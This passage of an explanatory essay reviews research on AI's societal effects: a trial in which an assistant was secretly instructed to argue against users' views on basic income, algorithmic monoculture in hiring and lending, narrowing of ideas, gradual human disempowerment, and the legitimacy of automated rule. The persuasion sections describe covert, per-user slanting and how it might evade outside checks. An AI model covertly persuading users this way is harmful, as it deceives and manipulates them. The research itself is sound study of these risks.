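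- Hidden persuasion (1,422 people): The assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
- Open persuasion (632 people): People used an ordinary version of the assistant for eight weeks, then had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.
- Control (1,106 people): People used the ordinary assistant, then talked with a chatbot about autumn in the final survey.

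Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views about it and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation. They secretly instructed the assistant to add one or two sentences about it when they fitted, at most once per conversation. All participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

After eight weeks, the hidden persuasion had shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069). The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). On a question about payments of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to changes in support of 1 and 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. The effect of the hidden persuasion was about as small as that of the redesigned social media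 feeds that reduced partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations.

### Why the hidden effect was so small

Many people in the hidden group never met the argument. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of them. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggestions for conversations about money and the economy, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. If the other 40 per cent were unaffected, the effect per exposed person was:

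0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

That is still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues also use a stricter calculation that counts only conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the hidden group raised the chance of having such a conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing by 0.51 instead gives an effect of 0.068, just under a fifth of 0.36.

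Limited exposure only partly explains the small effect in the hidden group. If each exposed person had changed as much as people did after the open conversation, the group's average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that.

Timing probably explains some of the rest. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but someone in the hidden group might have read two sentences about basic income in August and answered the survey at the end of September. In the British experiments of 2025, roughly 40 per cent of the effect of an open conversation remained after a month. If the same had happened here, the open effect would have fallen from 0.36 to about 0.14, or twice the hidden effect. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the open effect lasted,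 but they cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small.

One analysis looked at the 24 per cent of respondents who had a conversation suited to the subject within a day of the final survey. The effect per exposed person was 0.14, about two-fifths of the immediate effect of the open conversation. For conversations within the last seven days, it was 0.087. These figures are consistent with the effects fading, but people who had such conversations just before the survey may have differed from the others.

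The hidden argument was also short, typically with 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. If people change their minds mainly when they receive many facts, a passing remark should have little effect. Repeating it did not seem to help. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views changed no more. Both averages were low, so the trial did not test what happens when someone encounters an argument dozens of times.

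Secrecy was probably a smaller obstacle. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For some, it had hidden instructions to present social media favourably, while for others it gave a balanced view. The slanted version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore have a clear and fairly lasting effect when the user is already discussing the subject.

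Some people noticed the hidden persuasion. The hidden group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade than the control group did, by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or to recommend it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would risk losing users if it secretly persuaded them. But the hidden group trusted and used the assistant about as much as the control group did. Participants had a financial reason to stay, so the trial can't show how many customers a company would lose.

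### When users raise the subject themselves

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate how much chatbots threaten democracy. This is convincing for an assistant that slips political remarks into other conversations, but less so when users raise the subject themselves. Someone who asks whom to vote for has already given the assistant an opportunity to persuade them.

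Such questions make up a small share of what people ask. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, in which about 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. But the share of people who ask can be much larger than the share of conversations. If someone has 200 conversations in an autumn and asks about the ballot in one, that is only 0.5 per cent of their conversations, but it may still affect their vote. On the trial's own platform, only 1,501 of 202,521 conversations, or 0.7 per cent, concerned the 2026 midterm elections. If each came from a different person, nearly half of the 3,160 participants raised the subject.

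A biased assistant could have more opportunities to influence people through advice about health or purchases than through politics. A person who asks which of two insurance policies to buy, or whether a rash needs a doctor, expects a recommendation and may have no firm opinion. As in the experiment on social media, a slant would affect the main answer rather than a passing remark. The results for basic income and social media can't show how large the effect would be for this kind of advice, since people may check a medical answer more carefully or compare prices.

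More capable models might find more openings for hidden persuasion. Most participants in the trial used only the default model, DeepSeek V3.2, and the assistant raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the hidden group's conversations. On the platform, 1.8 per cent of conversations were about economic problems and 4.5 per cent were about everyday matters of money and work. If those were the only natural openings, the assistant used about half of them, and a model that used them all would raise basic income less than twice as often. A better model might also notice less obvious connections or make a stronger case in two sentences. A company could also train a model to persuade rather than rely on instructions alone, and such training was effective in the British study.

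A company could also have its assistant favour one side across many political questions rather than argue about a single policy. This would give it many more chances to influence users, but outsiders could check for the slant by regularly asking the assistant the same questions. The slant would be harder to detect if the assistant tailored its answers to what it knew about each user, as the assistant in the trial did when it argued against each person's own view.

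## How beneficial decisions can add up to a shared loss

Even if nobody has deliberately slanted an AI system, its ordinary mistakes and tendencies can affect millions of people who rely on it in the same way. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same system, so that their errors coincide. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field is planted with the same variety.

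Monoculture can also do harm under normal conditions, which the comparison does not capture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can happen even if the shared system is more accurate than the separate judgements it replaces.

### Two employers and one ranking

In their model, two employers each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each applicant has a true value that is the same for both employers, but neither can observe it. An employer can have its own recruiter rank the applicants or buy a ranking from a vendor. The recruiters make independent mistakes, while everyone who buys from the vendor gets the same list. One employer, chosen at random, hires the person at the top of its list. The other then hires the highest-ranked person still available on its own list.

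Suppose there are three applicants, one excellent and two equally unsuitable. A recruiter ranks the excellent applicant first 50 per cent of the time, second 30 per cent and last 20 per cent. The vendor ranks her first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 20 per cent, so its ranking is better. The table shows how likely the employers are to hire her.

| Rankings used | Employer A hires her | Employer B hires her | Either hires her |
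|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 41.25% | 41.25% | 82.5% |
| A uses the vendor, B its recruiter | 47.5% | 38% | 85.5% |
| Both use the vendor | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Employer A has a better chance of hiring the excellent applicant if it uses the vendor, whatever B does. Its chance is 47.5 per cent instead of 41.25 if B uses a recruiter, and 40 instead of 38 if B uses the vendor. The same is true of B, so both buy the ranking, and each ends up with a 40 per cent chance instead of the 41.25 per cent it would have had if the vendor had never existed. This is because when the vendor's first choice is a mistake, the second employer has to take the next name on the same list, which is the excellent applicant only half the time. A recruiter making a fresh judgement would have picked her 65 per cent of the time.

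The employers are in much the same position as the drivers with the navigation app, who each gain by following it but as a group lose more than they gain. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the employers' situation to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road slows everyone's journey.

They prove that, for recruiters of any given accuracy, some more accurate shared ranking will produce this trap, provided two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list must still be better on average than the second name on that list. Second, the employer who hires second must do better when the first employer used a less accurate ranking, because that leaves better candidates behind.

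If the vendor is only as accurate as a recruiter, the first condition implies that an employer whose rival uses the vendor does better with its own recruiter. As the vendor improves, it reaches a point where that employer would do equally well with either. The rival is now choosing more accurately than a recruiter would, so by the second condition it leaves weaker applicants behind. If both employers use the vendor at this point, both are worse off than if each had used its own recruiter, yet the slightest further improvement makes buying the ranking the rational choice.

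Employers are no worse off sharing a ranking than using separate recruiters if the shared ranking is good enough. In the example, a vendor that placed the excellent applicant in the top two more than 82.5 per cent of the time would do better than two recruiters. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) also show, in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, that for any number of employers and rankings, the best possible total value of the people hired is at most twice the total when each employer chooses for itself. This holds if every ranking is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. They find the result reassuring, though a loss of nearly half would be serious. In the example, the loss is about 6 per cent compared with the best arrangement, in which only one employer uses the vendor.

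### Five lenders

Monoculture can also shut particular people out. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject a sound applicant 20 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five reject the same sound applicant is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

The lenders then replace their separate methods with a shared system that wrongly rejects only 10 per cent of sound applicants. All five lenders now reject the same people, so the chance that a sound applicant is rejected by every lender is 10 per cent, about 300 times higher than before.

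If 100,000 sound applicants apply to all five lenders, the separate methods produce 100,000 wrong rejections but leave only about 32 people without any loan. The shared system produces half as many wrong rejections but leaves 10,000 people without a loan. A regulator who audited each lender separately would see that each had halved its errors. The shared system harms people who would otherwise have got a loan by shopping around, but people who apply to only one lender are better off, because their chance of a wrong rejection falls from 20 to 10 per cent.

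Real lenders are seldom fully independent or identical. Suppose the five use different software but the same credit files, and for 1 per cent of sound applicants the file contains an error that misleads all of them. Their other mistakes are independent, and each still rejects 20 per cent of sound applicants overall. The chance of total exclusion is then:

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.192⁵) ≈ 0.0103

That is 32 times the chance with full independence, although the lenders share only a small part of their errors. Adding more lenders who use the same files could not reduce the chance below 1 per cent. Even one lender with an independent method can reduce it substantially. If four lenders share the system with a 10 per cent error rate and the fifth uses a separate method that errs 20 per cent of the time, the chance that all five err is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if all five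 shared the system.

Shared faults can also lead lenders to approve too many loans. *Credit Scores* (2024) describes credit scores as key to US consumer lending. It cites evidence that mortgage arrears rose markedly among people with high scores during the 2007–2009 housing crisis, so the scores had apparently understated the risk.

### Evidence from hiring

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications submitted between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers that used the same screening company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. The company then used a model for each position to assess whether they played like people already doing the job. It reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so a poor performance could count against someone in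 many applications.

Among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected about 10 per cent for all four. Among those who applied to ten, it rejected 4 per cent for all ten. Independent decisions with the same rejection rates would have produced lower figures. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Even the least successful of the 939 applicants in the simulation would have passed 52 of the 495 models.

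Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and the pattern of rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is limited because the experimenters made their fictitious applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and a weak one will be rejected repeatedly even by employers who judge separately. Some of the excess rejections at pymetrics were therefore probably correct, but the data don't show who would have done the jobs well.

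Buying AI models from different companies may not make employers' decisions independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. In a simulation with real CVs, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent if the employers had picked applicants at random. Some of those people may have been unsuitable.

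In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) link this agreement to post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions. They gave ten models a vacancy and two invented applicants, and varied the name and graduation date of one. Post-training made the models better at choosing people whose skills fitted the job, but also made them agree more. The share of applicants rejected by every model rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. For the worst-affected demographic group it was 21.7 per cent, largely because eight of the ten models had become less favourable to older applicants. The models were small by current standards, so the figures may not hold for the best ones. But the result fits Premise 4 closely, since the training that would give each employer a better tool would also leave more people with no employer willing to interview them.

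### The case for a shared system

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. Using a single algorithm may change which people miss out, but not how many. An applicant whom one employer narrowly rejects may be the next employer's first choice, because the person who beat them has already been hired.

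This is a good objection to conclusions about unemployment drawn from rejection rates like those above. It is weaker for the five lenders, who can approve everyone above a fixed standard as long as they have money to lend. It is also weaker for insurance and for benefits that anyone who qualifies can claim. Even where places are limited, it matters if the same people miss out every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings would change.

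Successful applicants can also gain from monoculture. If all employers rank people the same way, those at the top get many offers and can take the job they like best. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, people who got jobs were happiest with them when every employer used the same model. But using one model reduced the advantage of applying widely. Thirty applications made a person about twice as likely to get a job as one application did, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random. Employers did best with the latest models from several companies, which suggests accuracy can matter more than variety.

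A single system could also include the independent judgements that monoculture normally loses. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan, employers who averaged their separate estimates into one shared score hired slightly better people than employers who each used their own estimate, and somewhat better people than employers who all used one ordinary algorithm. But the shared score depends on those separate estimates, and once everyone uses it, each employer has less reason to pay for its own. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help, because an employer with new information can hire good people whom its rivals have overlooked.

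They are more concerned that a shared system will stop trying alternatives. In another simulation, 1,000 people chose between two options of unknown quality, each picking whichever had done better so far. When everyone saw the same results, a few unlucky results could lead them all to abandon the better option for good. When they were split into groups that did not share results, one group often kept using the better option, and the groups together were more likely to produce enough evidence to identify it.

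### Better work, less variety

Something similar can happen when people use AI to produce ideas. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked participants to write very short stories or explain odd events, such as stars vanishing one by one. Some worked alone, some finished an AI draft, and some had the AI finish theirs. In general, as the share of people using the AI grew, average quality rose and variety across the group fell. Both effects were largest if people copied the AI's answer.

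Their measure of variety is the average difference between two pieces of work picked at random:

variety = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

Here x is the share of people who use the AI. H is the average difference between two unaided pieces, A the average difference between two AI-assisted pieces, and M the average difference between an unaided piece and an AI-assisted one. Suppose H is 0.6, A is 0.3 and M is 0.65. Variety is 0.6 when nobody uses the AI and rises slightly, to 0.606, when 10 per cent do, because these users bring in ideas that the others lack. It falls to 0.55 when half of people use the AI and to 0.3 when everyone does. A trial with a few early users could therefore show that AI adds variety, even though universal use would halve it.

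How people use the AI matters a great deal. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the others in its group, so higher numbers mean less variety.

| Writers | No AI | AI supplied ideas | AI refined the writer's own idea |
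|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became clearly less varied when the AI supplied the ideas, and non-native speakers' metaphors were no longer detectably more varied than native speakers'. When the AI only refined people's own ideas, their metaphors stayed about as varied as those written without AI, though the accompanying explanations became more alike in style. Judges who did not know who had used AI generally gave higher ratings to people who had received its ideas. A writer who wants a good rating therefore has a reason to take ideas from the AI, even though this reduces variety across the group the most.

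The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes the same pattern outside writing. In a study of 52,000 chess players, AI feedback improved individual play, but players converged on similar openings. In the most extreme case the review cites, only 6 per cent of ideas for a toy were unique when people used ChatGPT, compared with 100 per cent when people worked without it.

Using AI does not always reduce variety. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), people who received story ideas from a diverse set of AI personas wrote stories at least as varied as those written without AI. The study was small, so it shows that the method can work, but not that it usually will. Nguyen and colleagues also found that a mixture of models and closer collaboration between person and AI reduced the loss of variety.

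More variety is not always better. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) describes a word-guessing game in which the share of different words among the guesses was 0.86 for people playing alone, 0.58 for mixed groups of people and AI, and 0.37 for AI alone. Some of the variety among people playing alone may have been noise, and groups naturally made more similar guesses as they got closer to the answer. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) notes that some of the best-known evidence comes from everyday tasks, such as thinking of a gift, that were designed to test individuals rather than groups.

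There is good evidence that ideas become less varied when many people use the same model to come up with them for a short task. It is less certain whether this harms science, business or the arts. Similar birthday messages do society no harm, but if a thousand laboratories all test the same few hypotheses, they might miss the right one.

### When people shaped by AI train the next AI

Narrowing could reinforce itself, because people now learn from language models that are trained on what people write. A student who has picked up a chatbot's way of arranging an argument may use it in an essay written without help, and that essay may become training data for a later model.

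Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno distinguish this from model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of other models lose information about how people write. Developers can reduce model collapse by filtering out machine-written text or by keeping text from before language models existed. Neither remedy makes what people write now independent again. The student's essay would pass any accurate filter because a person wrote it.

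Some evidence supports the first half of this loop. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research showing that words typical of language models have become more common in academic writing and in speech on podcasts. They acknowledge that nobody has studied the complete loop, in which more uniform human work makes the next model more uniform.

How much variety is lost depends on whether anything restores it. If each new generation of models cut variety by 5 per cent and nothing restored it, about 40 per cent would be gone after ten generations. But people also have new experiences, disagree, and may avoid a style once it sounds machine-written. If this added as much variety as the models removed, the loss would stop.

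### Gradual disempowerment

Employers who use the same ranking and writers who get ideas from the same source still run their own affairs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same kind of process could cost humanity its influence over the economy, culture and the state. People would hand over one function after another because AI did each of them better or more cheaply, and no AI system would have to seize power.

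The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, and customers with earnings to spend. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Ideas need people to spread them, so a culture that ruined its members tended to die out with them. On this view, people have influence because they are needed, as well as through their votes and consumer choices, which are more visible.

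If AI can do people's work, fight wars and produce films, institutions lose one reason to look after people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, but a sufficiently general AI could take over the new tasks as well. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. *Position* (2026) makes the same comparison and urges governments to tax the use of AI models before they lose the incentive to do so.

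The claim about need is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues overstate it when they write that institutions have stayed aligned with people's interests "only because" they needed human participation. Slave-owning societies depended heavily on enslaved people's work but did not serve their interests, because enslaved people could not safely withhold that work. Modern states support many people who will never work again, such as pensioners. That may be because pensioners vote and the workers who pay for them expect to grow old, but this would still mean that laws, votes and sympathy matter too. Oil states also support this view, since Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and remained one.

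Kulveit and colleagues then argue that anyone who held back from using AI would be at a competitive disadvantage. A company that kept people in charge of its investments would lose to one whose AI decided faster, and a country that kept human officers in every military decision might fear a rival that didn't. The argument is more convincing for competition between countries than for competition within one. Governments limit how long lorry drivers may work, and because the limit applies to every haulier, no company falls behind by obeying it. Laws could require human decisions in the same way. No government can bind all its rivals like this, and agreements between states are hard to enforce.

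Competition also doesn't always push companies towards the same choice. A company that holds back from using AI loses out only if human judgement adds less than it costs. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a company can sometimes gain by judging differently from everyone else.

The last part of the argument is that losses in one area would weaken people in the others. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves poverty, but citizens now depend for their living on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If a later government cut the payments, people could not pressure it by striking, because nobody would need their work. Companies made rich by AI could also pay for lobbying and for media that defended the cuts. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that checks and balances may fail, because the ties between economy, culture and state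 can spread a loss of influence as easily as they can correct one.

### Whether powerful AI would make people powerless

People could still own companies, vote and pass laws. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, relies on this to answer the objection that its proposal would hasten gradual disempowerment. It argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could redistribute wealth to those who lose their jobs.

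Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might own capital, receive payments and live very well while their share of influence over the economy shrank. They call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer reliably obtain even food or housing, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Voting might also continue while AI systems advised politicians, drafted laws and carried them out.

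These replies show that formal rights might not be enough, but they don't show that those rights would be useless. Shareholders and voters have always depended on managers and officials who know more than they do, but have still sometimes dismissed them. The right to vote would be in most danger if AI also replaced the police and soldiers who might refuse to help a government ignore an election. This risk is more specific than people's general loss of economic usefulness, and a legislature could address it separately.

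The philosopher Adam Bales asked in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) what would have to be true for AI power to mean human disempowerment. As *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises his account, there are three ways this could happen:

- Domination: AI systems actively exercise power over people.
- Incapacitation: AI systems undermine people's power to get things they want.
- Disenfranchisement: AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future.

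AI becoming powerful does not necessarily make people powerless, because one party can gain power without another losing it. A power station is extremely powerful in the ordinary sense but causes none of these losses to the people it supplies. AI that cured diseases on request would similarly add to what people could do. People can also suffer one of these losses without the others. They might be healthy, rich and free from interference, yet have no real say in what happened to the world. Relative disempowerment resembles this, and people disagree about how bad it would be. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems, which would make disenfranchisement in this sense easier to accept.

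Capable AI could also strengthen human control. An assistant could explain a 900-page bill to a voter, find the clause that benefits one company and help draft an objection. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who check AI decisions may have to rely on yet more AI. That is less of a problem if the checking AI's errors are independent of the errors made by the AI it checks. If a ministry and its critics all used similar models, they would probably miss the same faults, and evidence from Kim and colleagues suggests that choosing a different supplier might not prevent this. As with the fifth lender, even one independent source of judgement could make a large difference.

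### Pace and reversibility

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the scenarios of gradual change proposed by Kulveit and colleagues and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, pointing out that these scenarios openly or tacitly assume uninterrupted technological progress. Continued progress is a reasonable expectation given how quickly AI has improved, but it is not certain. If AI stopped improving while companies and governments still needed people for a fifth of their essential work, the people doing that work might have more bargaining power than before, though everyone else could have less.

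Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified economic model in which wages rise for some time as AI spreads, then collapse before AI can do everything. If the model is right, rising wages are not evidence against the thesis, but this also makes the thesis hard to test before it is too late to act. The researchers therefore suggest tracking more direct measures, such as the share of national income that goes to AI rather than to workers or owners, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

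*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how the loss might become effectively irreversible through small, apparently sensible decisions, each of which saves time or money, until shutting down the AI would be as disruptive as shutting down the power grid. The comparison also supports a more hopeful view, that people can depend on something and still have some control over it. Governments regulate the companies that supply electricity, and hospitals have generators in case it fails.

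*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks whether people could take a function back in practice, not whether they have the right to. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical means to switch off a system but be unable to function without it. This is less likely if it has independent backup systems, staff who still know how to do the work and rehearsed procedures for switching over. A tax office, for example, could process a sample of returns without AI each year and record the time taken and errors made. If these rose steadily, the office would learn that it was losing the ability to work without AI while it still had the means to preserve that ability.

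## Whether better decisions are enough to make automated rule legitimate

A tax office that could still work without AI might let software assess everyone's taxes because it makes fewer mistakes. But the office can also fine people and seize their property, and Premise 4 implies that the public could lose accountable control over this power even as the decisions improve. Whether that loss matters depends on what gives anyone the right to rule.

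### What makes power legitimate

Power is legitimate if the people who hold it have a right to use it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) distinguishes legitimacy from public acceptance, because people can be wrong about who deserves power, and also from accuracy, fairness and efficiency. If a tax expert broke into the tax office and sent out accurate and fair bills, the expert would still have no right to demand payment.

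Some philosophers nevertheless tie the right to rule closely to results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Joseph Raz thinks an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. For example, people who ought to pay a fair share of tax will probably get closer to it by paying the official bill than by working out the amount themselves. If software calculated the bills better than officials did, Raz's test would seem to favour the software.

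Danaher says in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that legitimacy depends on both results and procedures. If only results mattered, a court could legitimately mistreat witnesses whenever this produced more accurate verdicts. If only procedures mattered, a process that treated everyone with respect would be legitimate even if it clearly led to terrible decisions.

### From rule by experts to rule by algorithms

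Danaher models his argument on David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. The case for epistocracy, which Estlund rejects, has three premises and a conclusion:

- Some outcomes of public decisions are better than others, however people reach them, and legitimacy depends on achieving the better ones.
- In any society, some people know more than others about which outcomes are better.
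- If so, public decisions are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
- Authority should therefore go mainly to the people who know most.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but denies that this gives them authority. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even if one religion were true and its leaders knew best how to govern, they could not use this to justify ruling people who doubted it. Estlund thinks a justification for power must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Qualified views exclude those of people who want to subordinate other races, for example, but include many that are merely mistaken.

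Accuracy still matters to Estlund. A coin toss between two laws would treat all citizens equally, but it would be a poor reason to obey either law. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even if the jury got it wrong. The verdict has this force partly because trials tend to reach the right answer. Democracy likewise needs to do better than chance, but it need not be the most accurate method available.

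Estlund's objection is weaker when anyone can check how well the experts perform. People of every religion could agree that a program calculates tax correctly under the existing rules, but they are much less likely to agree that it has set the right tax rate for the rich.

Danaher replaces the knowledgeable people with algorithms, which turns epistocracy into algocracy. He argues:

- Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to participate in it and understand it.
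- Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
- Increasing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decision-making.

A government might adopt a simple system because it is fast and accurate, then replace it with more complex ones for the same reasons. Premises 3 and 4 could both be true of public power in this way.

### Hidden systems and incomprehensible ones

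Danaher distinguishes the concern that governments may collect and use people's data secretly and without consent from the concern that people may be unable to understand how a system reaches its decisions. If a tax office secretly used shopping records to choose whom to audit, publishing the practice would end the secrecy. But if the office published a model with a billion numerical settings, the people it chose could inspect the model and still not understand why they were chosen.

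Danaher illustrates the problem of understanding with Amazon's warehouses. Software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so a book may sit next to a kettle. The workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher thinks similarly vague knowledge is not enough when a state exercises power. If software selects people for tax audits, those people should know more than that the software is meant to find likely evaders. They should be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, although they need not understand every line of code.

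He gives three reasons why this is difficult. Companies and governments protect their systems with secrecy laws, machine learning can produce rules that even programmers can't interpret, and each new system interacts with many older ones. These reasons don't apply equally to every system. The risk score in the Wisconsin trial, for instance, adds up points for only nine factors.

Danaher's claim that legitimate procedures "must" allow participation and understanding also seems too strong for someone who thinks legitimacy depends partly on results. On that view, very good results might compensate for some loss of understanding. Danaher accepts this trade-off, so his argument is better read as identifying a drawback of opaque systems than as proving that they are all illegitimate.

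### Resistance and accommodation

The writer Evgeny Morozov urges people to resist such systems by blocking or dismantling them. Danaher doubts that this is practical, because people depend on the technologies that supply the data and hardly notice them any more. He also doubts that it would be right, because software can help an understaffed tax office catch evaders, which brings in money for public services. Software might also treat people more fairly. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, though Danaher points out that programmers can build the same bias into the software.

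The other response is to keep the systems but find ways for people to understand and influence them. Danaher argues that people reviewing the decisions can't properly check a system they don't understand. If governments used only systems that specialists could understand, citizens and courts would have to rely on those specialists, which would replace algocracy with epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable.

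Danaher also considers improving people's mental abilities with drugs or implants. Suitable treatments may not exist in time, and modest improvements would not help anyone follow a process far beyond human understanding. Another proposal is for citizens to record officials, much as the state watches citizens. This might prove that an official lied, but it would not explain a model's output.

His last proposal is to give everyone an AI partner that explains the systems affecting them. He objects that companies and governments would still hold most of the data, and that someone else would have to build the partner. He also cites chess teams of a person and a computer, in which strong players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often. People might therefore end up deferring to their partners too.

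AI assistants have made this proposal much more practical than in 2016. Danaher compares an AI partner to a calculator, which gives an answer without requiring the user to understand the calculation. But an assistant can also teach, for example by explaining which payslip led to a tax bill and how to dispute it. His worry about who builds the partner still applies, especially if the tax office and the assistant use similar models.

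Danaher thinks the most workable answer may combine human review with human enhancement, possibly including AI partners. The law could restrict governments to systems that experts can understand, and enhancement could stop those experts from becoming a ruling class. He doubts that the enhancements will arrive in time.

### Who owes an explanation

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public. If an office refuses a benefit on secret evidence, for example, the claimant cannot answer that evidence. Volkov argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by these duties in the relevant sense, so the standards used to judge human rulers apply to them with less force. Volkov concludes that critics of algocracy need a different argument,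 but this does not show that algocracy is legitimate.

Volkov's is a good reply to the claim that opacity is always wrong in itself. But the minister who installs the software can still owe people a hearing, even if the software can't. Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a relation between the people subject to a system and the people who have power through it, including its designers. On their account, officials cannot escape their duties by delegating decisions to a system that has none. Volkov's reply therefore matters most in a more extreme case, in which an algorithm governs and no person or institution remains in charge.

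In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Seth Lazar argues that power must normally serve justified ends, follow proper procedures and belong to people with the authority to use it. He adds that the public must be able to check that the last two conditions are met, so the people in charge must be able to explain their systems.

Lazar imagines a town that uses software to choose 1,000 litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. Nobody can tell the constable from an impostor, so Lazar concludes that the town's attempt to give the constables authority has failed.

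The explanation need not cover every calculation. Lazar thinks officials owe it mainly to the political community, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can understand, and that they can often explain the system as a whole rather than each decision. They should be able to show:

- which rules the system applies and what evidence it uses
- whether it treats similar cases alike
- whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a decision
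- who is responsible for the system and who authorised them

Officials could provide much of this even for a model that nobody fully understands, so Lazar's standard is easier to meet than Danaher's appears to be. Lazar still sees a loss in relying on such models. He compares a society that does so to a person who follows an astrologer's advice and happens to prosper. Because the person has little idea why their choices are good, they are less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands them.

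### The kind master

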